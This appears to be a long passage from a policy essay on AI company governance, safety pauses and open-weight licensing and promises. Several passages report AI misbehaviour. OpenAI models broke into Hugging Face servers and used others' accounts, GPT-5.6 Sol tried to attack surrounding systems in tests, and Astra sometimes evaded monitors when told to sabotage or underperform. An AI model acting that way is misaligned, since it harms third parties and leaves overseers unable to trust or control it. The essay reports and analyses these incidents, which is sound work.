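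Other people were also pressing OpenAI to act. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded details within days. California's attorney general is investigating the attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites a Politico report from 4 September. His office can ask for the SSC's records, so it may learn what the committee knew and when. No findings had appeared when the report card was published.

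In mid-September OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting future ones. The campaigners stress that it did so only after the scandal. This is true of the main disclosure, but OpenAI had already admitted on 28 July that its models had used a small number of other people's accounts on other services, some of them in unrelated tests. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, with independent audits and shutdown controls.

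### The pause before GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI made its most expensive known safety decision when it paused some reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. The pause in this stage of training, which rewards a model for good results, lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but said the attack had shown how urgent they were.

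The other reason was a model called Astra, which looked able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls this level "Critical" and had committed the company to pausing when a model reached it. OpenAI kept that commitment, apparently significantly disrupting its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they met a stricter standard.

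But the Preparedness Framework is a company policy that an ordinary company could also adopt. Under OpenAI's procedures, an internal group of safety leaders advises management, while the SSC oversees the process from the board. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra down. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's detailed account of the delay, published on 1 September, credits the framework and does not mention the SSC.

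A pause was also in OpenAI's financial interest. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had just broken into another company's servers. A second attack by a more capable model could have cost far more than two weeks of training. The cost of the pause is hard to estimate because OpenAI missed no announced release date for Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In tests with the product's cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra refused many more requests for help with hacking. It runs monitors on Astra whenever the model uses tools, which takes a lot of computing power.

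But the monitors were also less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to sabotage a task or to underperform on purpose. OpenAI argued that Astra was better behaved overall and that most of these failures came from tests designed to provoke them. That may be a good argument for release, but the SSC has the power to reject it, and the overview does not give the committee's view. A sentence on what the committee had considered, and why it was satisfied, would have given outsiders some evidence that it had made its own decision.

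### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

Six days after Astra's release, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, but the Foundation says he attends the Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

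Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these were rough personal beliefs. He added that his appointment did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can check from outside.

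The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum under the memorandum and suggests it was a public relations move. The appointment met the attorneys general's demand for a second Foundation-only director, but they had not required an alignment expert, much less one who thinks OpenAI's safety work falls short. A year earlier, Not For Private Gain had said that choosing someone with relevant expertise would be a sign of good faith.

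Some of Christiano's peers fear that the company will change him more than he changes it. In the comments on his statement, one critic who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity. Another asked about the non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had never said so publicly before. He holds no OpenAI shares, so he has less to lose than many directors if he slows the company down.

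If the committee's membership has otherwise stayed the same, Christiano and Kolter are the only two of its five members without a vote on OpenAI Group's board. The other three can outvote them, but the two would know if a serious warning was overridden, and either could resign. No public decision yet shows Christiano's influence.

### Anthropic's delay and Google DeepMind

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay than OpenAI's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company had put off the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model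 for research into more capable ones.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for the delay. The trustees help choose directors and do not manage training. The founders are a likelier cause, because Amodei is one of them, but their beliefs probably mattered more than their legal rights. They already controlled the company in February 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it weakened its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. In August, after OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The Trust and the founders were in place throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain why the company changed course in November.

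Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after selling shares to the public. Its structure made the announcement safer because new shareholders who disliked the news could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. The founders would have the same protection if they decided to go faster.

The delay may also be too short to matter much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate covers only timing, and six weeks of security work could matter more than those few days if it stops someone from stealing a model.

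Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company, Alphabet, with no nonprofit above it and no trust choosing its directors. Yet since 2024 it has had a policy much like OpenAI's, the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major laboratory had recently disclosed cybersecurity incidents, and that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Companies can therefore adopt written thresholds and publicly promise caution without nonprofit control. A company's structure might still affect whether it keeps its promises when they become expensive, but no one can make that comparison until Google faces a similar choice in public.

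### Do they all choose the money?

Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on their structure, their conduct and the ways people could enforce their missions. The AI Now Institute published her comparison eleven days before Anthropic's delay. She finds that all three companies claim AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but put their financial interests first whenever those interests conflict with that claim.

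She attributes this to the cost of AI. A company that must keep raising billions cannot disappoint investors for long, whatever its charter requires. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The similar behaviour of such different companies is good evidence for Lévesque's view. But all three are leaders in an expensive race. A developer that consistently put its mission first might have raised less money, fallen behind and never appeared in the comparison. Ai2 and EleutherAI remained nonprofits and are much smaller. Her finding may reflect what it takes to stay at the frontier more than what nonprofit control does in general.

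Several decisions also fit her conclusion badly.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Financial reason to do it anyway | Part played by the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Nearly lost the company most of its staff and put a sale of employees' shares in doubt | None obvious | Direct, but reversed in four days |
| The SSC twice asks for models to be delayed | Not public | Possibly avoiding a harmful release | Direct |
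| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Avoiding a second attack before a listing | Not shown; OpenAI credits a company policy |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Protecting its models and reputation | Founders' votes shield the decision from investors |

These cases make it hard to accept that financial interest always wins. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a close race even though no incident forced it to. Caution may be profitable in the long run, but if every sacrifice for safety counts as hidden self-interest, no evidence could prove Lévesque wrong.

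A narrower version of her claim is better supported. Developers will accept delays of several weeks, with or without a nonprofit in charge, but none is known to have given up a lead or a major product for its mission. The 2023 dismissal put much more money at risk than any of the later delays, and it was the one decision that staff and investors overturned. To show that the Foundation can do better, its directors would have to keep a finished, profitable model off the market for months while rivals sold something similar.

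## How far open-weight promises bind other developers

OpenAI has seldom published the weights of its language models. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Stability AI and several Chinese companies have done so repeatedly, and most of their leaders have promised to continue. A developer's backers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded under a permissive licence, but the licence covers only that model. It doesn't oblige the developer to publish the next model, maintain the old one, or explain why if it stops releasing them.

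A developer that publishes a model's weights can do little to take them back, as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. The start-up Runway published the model's weights in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove them, then withdrew the request. In 2024 Runway deleted the model from its own page, but other people had copies and put them back online.

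### What a licence grants and withholds

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that many developers also use for weights. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and pass on the work free of charge. Users must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they change. The MIT licence is much shorter and requires only that users keep the notice. It doesn't mention patents or contain the word "irrevocable", so it leaves slightly more room for a dispute.

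Meta wrote its own, stricter licences for its Llama models. From Llama 2 onwards, a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission to use them. Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals and linked it to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* applies the limit on the day the model comes out, so a start-up that outgrows it later keeps its rights to that version but may need permission for the next. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.

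xAI's licence for Grok 2 is stricter still.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence | Grok 2 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Anyone | Anyone below the 700 million limit; larger companies need Meta's consent | Only within xAI's use policy |
| Training other models | Allowed | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Banned, except for modified versions of Grok |
| Can the developer end it? | Not while the user follows the terms | Yes, if the user breaks the terms | Yes; the licence is "revocable" |
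| Duty to release later models | None | None | None |

xAI (2025) last updated the Grok 2 terms more than two months after publishing the weights. Under these terms, anyone who breaks the rules or starts a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes copyright must delete every copy, including modified ones. The terms are also contradictory, because one clause bans people from using Grok's outputs to train other general-purpose models, while under another clause the agreement places no restrictions on outputs. A company's lawyers would hesitate to approve a product built on a model with these terms. An anonymous user could ignore them, so the right to revoke the license gives xAI power mainly over people who respect contracts.

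Developers may not be able to enforce their licence restrictions against everyone who uses the weights. Copyright protects what people create, and weights are numbers that a training program computes, so lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them. If it doesn't, the restrictions bind only people who accepted the licence as a contract, not someone who got a copy from a friend.

### Open in name

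David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even generous releases do not change who holds power. Anyone may modify a downloaded model, but a few companies still own the computing and data needed to train one. Those companies also gain when outsiders build on their models, because they can use the improvements for free.

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse graded more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, documentation and licence. Many systems that their makers called open source offered little beyond the weights, and developers were especially reluctant to describe their training data. The researchers call this open-washing.

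Later releases fit the pattern. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that Musk called the model "open source" when xAI published it, though the files are named Grok 2. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's work, lists the final weights and almost nothing else in its entry *Grok 2* (2026), with no training code, information about data or paper. Its reviewers found that the accompanying notes only explain how to run the model.

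A developer can release a model under a permissive licence without disclosing how it was trained. Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, but Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that the company withheld the data and the training recipe. A month earlier, Meta (2026) had published a summary of the training data for its larger model, Muse Spark, which described one category only as "a range of publicly available datasets".

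The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to call their models open source. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

A broken promise also does more harm when the developer has published only a model's weights. Once the developer stops releasing models, others can adjust the last one but can't easily replace it. If they also have its data and code, they can train a successor, provided they can pay for the computing. People who build on Grok 2 or Muse Glimmer therefore depend much more on the owner's next decision than people who build on OLMo, from the nonprofit institute Ai2.

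### Meta and xAI: one person decides

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls the company through shares with extra votes. In 2024 he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). But he said on a podcast the same year, quoted by Dataconomy, that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

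In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Zuckerberg had reserved an exception for safety, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in 2025, Chinese models had taken a large share of downloads, and Meta had spent billions on a new research group. On 5 August, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, an improved version that was also closed, and made no mention of open source. Five days later, it promised to publish the weights of a version of that model. That promise would be hard to explain if Muse Spark had been too dangerous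 to publish. Patience interprets such a quick reversal as a reaction rather than a strategy, and warns businesses that Meta has become hard to predict.

Meta kept the promise, releasing Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about nine weeks later. The model has 816 billion parameters and was given extra safety training, which Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* says Meta added because people can modify open weights. But the promise was modest, since Zuckerberg had committed Meta only to releasing "some" models "soon", according to PPC Land.

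Three days before that release, Meta had unveiled two more powerful models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept them closed, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. So Meta's policy in late 2026 is to publish strong models but keep the strongest closed. That fits badly with Zuckerberg's August letter, which said "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He could answer that Meta isn't keeping a closed model for itself if customers can use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic could defend their closed models in the same way.

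Zuckerberg also authorized a committee of independent directors to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and audit whether each release meets them. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, calls this a meaningful check, but adds that Zuckerberg's votes effectively decide who sits on the board. Patience suggests that the committee is meant to make openness depend on a process rather than one man's preference. The powers Meta has described are too limited to do much of that. The directors can set conditions that a model fails, but they have no stated power to order a release, so they could only make Meta less open.

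Musk made a much more exact promise. xAI had published its first model, Grok-1, under Apache 2.0 in March 2024, soon after he first sued OpenAI. When it released Grok 2.5 in August 2025, he said that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". In February 2026, with the six months nearly over, he answered "Yes" when asked whether it was still coming, according to TechBriefly (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that xAI had still not open-sourced it that summer. This is thin evidence, but anyone could check whether the model had been open-sourced.

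Unlike OpenAI's founding promises, Musk's promise to release weights had a date. He publicly missed it, but nobody could enforce the promise because a social media post gives its readers no right to the weights. He doesn't seem to have given a reason for the delay. xAI can release code quickly when openness is useful to it. In July 2026, users discovered that its coding tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company, and Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that xAI published the tool's code the next day.

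xAI had also taken on a wider public duty and dropped it. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a for-profit form similar to Delaware's PBC. The Decoder wrote at the time that the law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a published report. By May 2024 xAI had ended that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its own mission. It made no announcement, and the news channel CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later. SpaceX has since folded xAI into its AI unit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so the company that promised Grok 3 no longer stands on its own.

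### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has kept its word better than either. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it had no venture capitalists to satisfy at the start. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing quickly, and that publishing helps attract good researchers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its best reasoning model, R1, under the MIT licence and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs, but it kept its training data private. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, still counts DeepSeek among the Chinese open developers close to the American frontier in August 2026.

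This is a good record, but it depends on Liang's opinion of what is good for DeepSeek. He has given no outsider the right to hold him to it, and the Chinese state could give him reasons to change his mind.

Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, has been less consistent with its Qwen models. Its licence for the early ones required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission, but Alibaba later published many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that Qwen would be open and become the AI age's equivalent of Android, Google's free operating system for phones. At the same conference Alibaba launched its largest model, Qwen3-Max, which customers could use only through Alibaba's own services. AFP still listed Qwen among the leading open-weight models in October 2026. Like Meta, Alibaba gives away very good models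 and has sold access to its largest.

### Mistral and Stability AI: outside investors

Mistral released its first model, a small one, under the Apache 2.0 license in September 2023 and presented itself as Europe's open alternative to OpenAI. Five months later it launched a larger closed model, Mistral Large, and announced a deal in which Microsoft invested €15 million and sold the model on its cloud. Mistral also toned down the language about openness on its website. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that commercial products would pay for expensive research and that the company would keep offering both open and closed models.

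Mistral has made its largest models more open as it has raised more money, which suggests that investors don't always push a developer towards secrecy. It let people download the second version of Mistral Large in 2024, but only for research, and released the third under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025. In October 2026 it released the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4. By then its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Investors have a reason to like open weights because many of Mistral's customers are European companies and public bodies that want to run models on their own computers and pay for help in doing so. The need for revenue explains Mistral's closed model of 2024 better than Microsoft's investment does, because that investment was too small to account for it.

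Stability AI had no other business to pay for its releases. In October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion came out, it raised $101 million from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, promised AI "by the people, for the people". Training and running models cost far more than the company earned, and in December 2023 it began charging for commercial use of its newer models, saying it had to balance openness with making money. Mostaque resigned in March 2024 after months of pressure from investors. He said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI.

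By his own account, Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so his investors could not simply have removed him. They still had leverage, because Stability AI was running out of money and he needed more from them or other investors. New investors took over the financing in June 2024. That month, the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence so restrictive that users protested, and in July it made commercial use free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue. It kept those terms for the next version, released in October. The early models are still as free to use as they were at release.

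### Nonprofit research groups

EleutherAI and Ai2 have no shareholders, and they release far more than the companies do. EleutherAI's Pythia is a set of 16 models that researchers use to study how models learn. The group published the data, the code and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Ai2 does much the same with OLMo. A backer would gain little by pushing either group to become secretive, because no one can own the profits and others could carry on the work using the published data and code.

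Both groups still need computing power they can't afford to buy. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and trained an early large model on chips lent by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. When it became a nonprofit in 2023, its supporters included Stability AI, Hugging Face and another computing company, Lambda. Stability AI also supplied computing power for EleutherAI's Pythia models, and Stability AI's finances collapsed a year later.

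Ai2 is much richer. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and his estate continued to support it after his death. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised it $152 million for fully open models, with slightly more than half from Nvidia.

Smaller budgets weaken investors' hold on these groups but leave them dependent on a few donors and suppliers. That dependence is milder in that Nvidia can't make Ai2 withdraw OLMo. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people train and run their own models, so for now its interests match Ai2's. But it could reduce its support for reasons unrelated to Ai2's work, and a new government could cut the science budget. Such cuts would be more likely to make the next model small or late than closed. Neither group has trained a model near the size of Muse Spark Open, so their very strict commitment to openness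 covers models that matter less commercially.

### When it pays to give weights away

Companies have several self-interested reasons to publish weights. A free model can take customers and funding from rivals, as Sam Altman proposed in his 2022 email to OpenAI's board. It can also attract outside developers. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over how others built AI products, even while its competitors earned more by selling access. Popular open models also promote the products of companies that sell computing. Apple worked with Meta to make Muse Spark Open run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and few people would otherwise have a reason to buy two.

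Zuckerberg has complained for years that Apple's rules restrict what Meta can build for phones, and he has said he releases AI models so that no other company can restrict Meta in the same way. He also wrote in 2024 that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because Meta doesn't sell AI, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Patience makes a similar argument about Muse Glimmer. Meta had already paid to train the larger model behind it and would have earned very little by selling access to such a small model. Meta also saves the cost of running the model when people run it on their own laptops, but it loses the record of how they use it, which is valuable training data.

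These reasons do not last. Meta now sells access to its models, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that it plans to auction computing to paying users of its AI. The more it earns that way, the more revenue it would lose by giving away its best model. Meta published its models while it was behind and had nothing to sell, and it made Wonder a closed model when it believed it had caught up. A purely commercial explanation fits DeepSeek and Mistral less easily, since both have published their largest models, though neither has had a customer base like OpenAI's to lose.

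### What a binding promise would need

No developer discussed here has given outsiders an enforceable right to its next model, but ordinary software has a precedent. Since 1998, the owners of Qt, a toolkit for building desktop programs, have had an agreement with a foundation set up to protect KDE, a free-software project that depends on Qt. If the owner goes a year without publishing a free version, the foundation may release Qt on terms that let anyone use it, even in commercial products. The agreement has remained in force through several sales of the business.

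It works because KDE can act without first persuading a judge that the owner has betrayed a mission. It also helps that the Qt code is already public. A developer can keep a model's weights entirely secret, so an agreement about AI would need more:

- a description of what the developer will publish, including the licence and whether a reduced version counts;
- a date or event that starts the clock, such as two years after the first sale;
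- a safety exception that people with no stake in the developer apply and review;
- a named organisation that holds a copy of the weights and may publish them if the developer doesn't;
- a clause that binds anyone who buys the company and that the owner can't change alone.

Holding the copy would be the hardest part in practice. Criminals and foreign governments would like to steal it, so the organisation would need security as good as the developer's own. The organisation could instead hold only the key to an encrypted copy on the developer's computers, but then the developer could delete the copy.

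Investors might accept a promise to release a model's weights after two years more easily than they would admit. By then, most paying customers will have moved to newer models, so giving the old one away would cost little. The public would also gain less than from an earlier release. xAI published Grok 2 about a year after launching it, when people could already download better models from DeepSeek and Alibaba under far more permissive licences.

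## The arguments over openness and safety

Whether a binding promise of openness is desirable depends on whether openness is safe, which people have debated since the week after OpenAI's launch.

### The dispute of 2015

OpenAI's founders feared that one organisation would get far ahead of the others, and they worried most about Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. In June 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December the journalist Steven Levy asked both men whether sharing powerful AI would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than any other and it went wrong, nothing could counter it.

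Altman's answer assumes that the many AIs are about equally powerful and that their owners can control them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) disputed both assumptions. *Should AI Be Open?* imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral downloads it and finishes first, so the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

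Alexander's argument depends on AI progressing very quickly from animal to superhuman intelligence, and on such an AI being hard to control. He granted that if progress was slow and control easy, openness would stop people from gaining too much power by being the only ones with AI. But he thought this benefit was small compared with the risk of extinction. Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopoly and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. Ilya Sutskever conceded much of the argument two weeks later, in his email about becoming less open over time.

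The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against secret projects of that size. If he was right about the computing, a careless individual could do little with published research, though a careless company or government could still use it. His reply works less well for open weights than for research papers, because training is the expensive part and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the result.

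### Different kinds of openness

Much of this dispute treated openness as a single choice, but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) divided it into parts and reached a different verdict on each. The journal *Global Policy* accepted his paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, for publication in 2017.

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
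|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Spreads useful technology quickly | Makes the final race to advanced AI closer | Good in the near term, probably harmful late in the race |
| Data | Similar to science and code | Similar, plus loss of users' privacy | Similar to science and code |
| Safety methods | Helps every developer control its AI | May reveal other secrets | Clearly good if little else leaks |
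| Capabilities and forecasts | Helps society prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust between competitors | Little | Generally good |

He worried mainly that sharing science and code would leave the leading developer no time to be careful. Suppose a safety system takes six months to build and can only be built once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can stop and build it. If ten competitors are a few weeks behind, stopping means giving up the lead, and at least one of the ten will probably go ahead without the safety system. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

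Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may all build in the same flaw, so their AIs could fail together. He also observed that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet.

Bostrom considered a compromise in which a developer shares its research early, when doing so has few downsides, and stops before the race becomes dangerous. OpenAI later did roughly this. Bostrom had already pointed out that if a developer can reverse its openness, the policy is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. Competitors who expect to be shut out at the end have as much reason to hurry as before.

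### Measuring the danger of one release

Bostrom analysed policies, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release one set of weights. A declared commitment to openness does not change what those weights can do. If a charity and a hedge fund put identical files online, a criminal can do as much harm with either. The commitment can affect the danger only indirectly, through its effect on how many outsiders test the model, how competitors respond, when the developer publishes, what the law requires, and similar factors.

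To test those effects, one first needs a measure of danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
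3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left steps incomplete. They then assessed two threats. Open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because anyone could adapt an image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models.

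The finding on software flaws is now out of date because it rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Defenders benefit from such a model too, but knowing whether they or attackers benefit more would require a new assessment.

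Marginal risk can be written as a simple sum:

*marginal risk = (harm with the release − harm without it) − harm that defenders prevent by using the model*

Suppose the threat is attacks on hospitals' computers. All the numbers below are invented.

| Successful attacks per year | No comparable model available | Comparable model already available |
|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 100 | 140 |
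| With the release, before counting its use in defence | 160 | 146 |
| Prevented by defenders who use the released model | 20 | 2 |
| **Marginal risk** | **40** | **4** |

In the right-hand column, an earlier model has already raised the number of attacks from 100 to 140. The new release adds only a few more, perhaps because some criminals find it easier to run than the earlier one. The same weights are therefore ten times as dangerous in one situation as in the other, and the calculation does not include the developer's promises.

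The answer also depends on what the developer would have done instead. If it would have sold access to the model through an API, some criminals would have got past the safeguards. Suppose there would then have been 110 attacks a year. Publishing the weights when no comparable model exists leads to 140, so it adds 30 attacks a year.

gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, was closer to the right-hand column for at least one danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge.

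Even an accurate figure for marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risk against the wider benefits of openness or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### What a promise could change

The best argument that promises make releases safer is that they allow outside scrutiny. Bostrom suggested that developers fool themselves about a model's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback when it fails at something useful. Outsiders may correct that bias. But researchers can examine published weights whether or not anyone promised them, so a promise adds scrutiny only if it covers more than the weights. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the training data to tell whether a model scored well on a test because the data included the answers.

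Scrutiny is also much more useful before release than after it. A developer can correct a flaw in a closed model for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, explains that the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A promise to let outsiders test each model before publication would therefore do more for safety than a promise to publish.

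The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, took this approach with its model GLM-5.3. It had selected security partners test the model first, then gave more people access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the source for this account. Z.AI wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so the company is describing its own conduct. In the hospital example, if testers found a dangerous ability in time for the developer to remove it, the 160 attacks might fall to 150, and the marginal risk from 40 to 30.

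An open release can, however, weaken the safeguards on closed models if their developers respond by relaxing them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen AI developers with published safety policies compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI's policy let it reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

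Such a response normally follows a release, but a promise alone might trigger one. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also covered a competitor that was "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protections. A believable announcement that a very capable model would soon be open could count as evidence of that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if developers factor in the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. No public example shows a promise of open weights having this effect.

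A promise to share the benefits of AI could also ease competition. Bostrom argued that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose. OpenAI's early promises did not obviously have this effect. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI became a close competitor to DeepMind, and that OpenAI's published research made it easier to create more competitors, some of them probably less careful.

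If a developer has promised a release date and tests reveal a problem a week before it, the developer must either break its promise or publish a model it has doubts about. Delay is usually the smaller mistake, because the developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety.

Developers seem to have felt little of this pressure so far. xAI, for example, missed its date for Grok 3 and faced no penalty. The pressure would grow if promises became enforceable, so a binding promise needs a safety exception much more than a casual one does.

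### Many small increases

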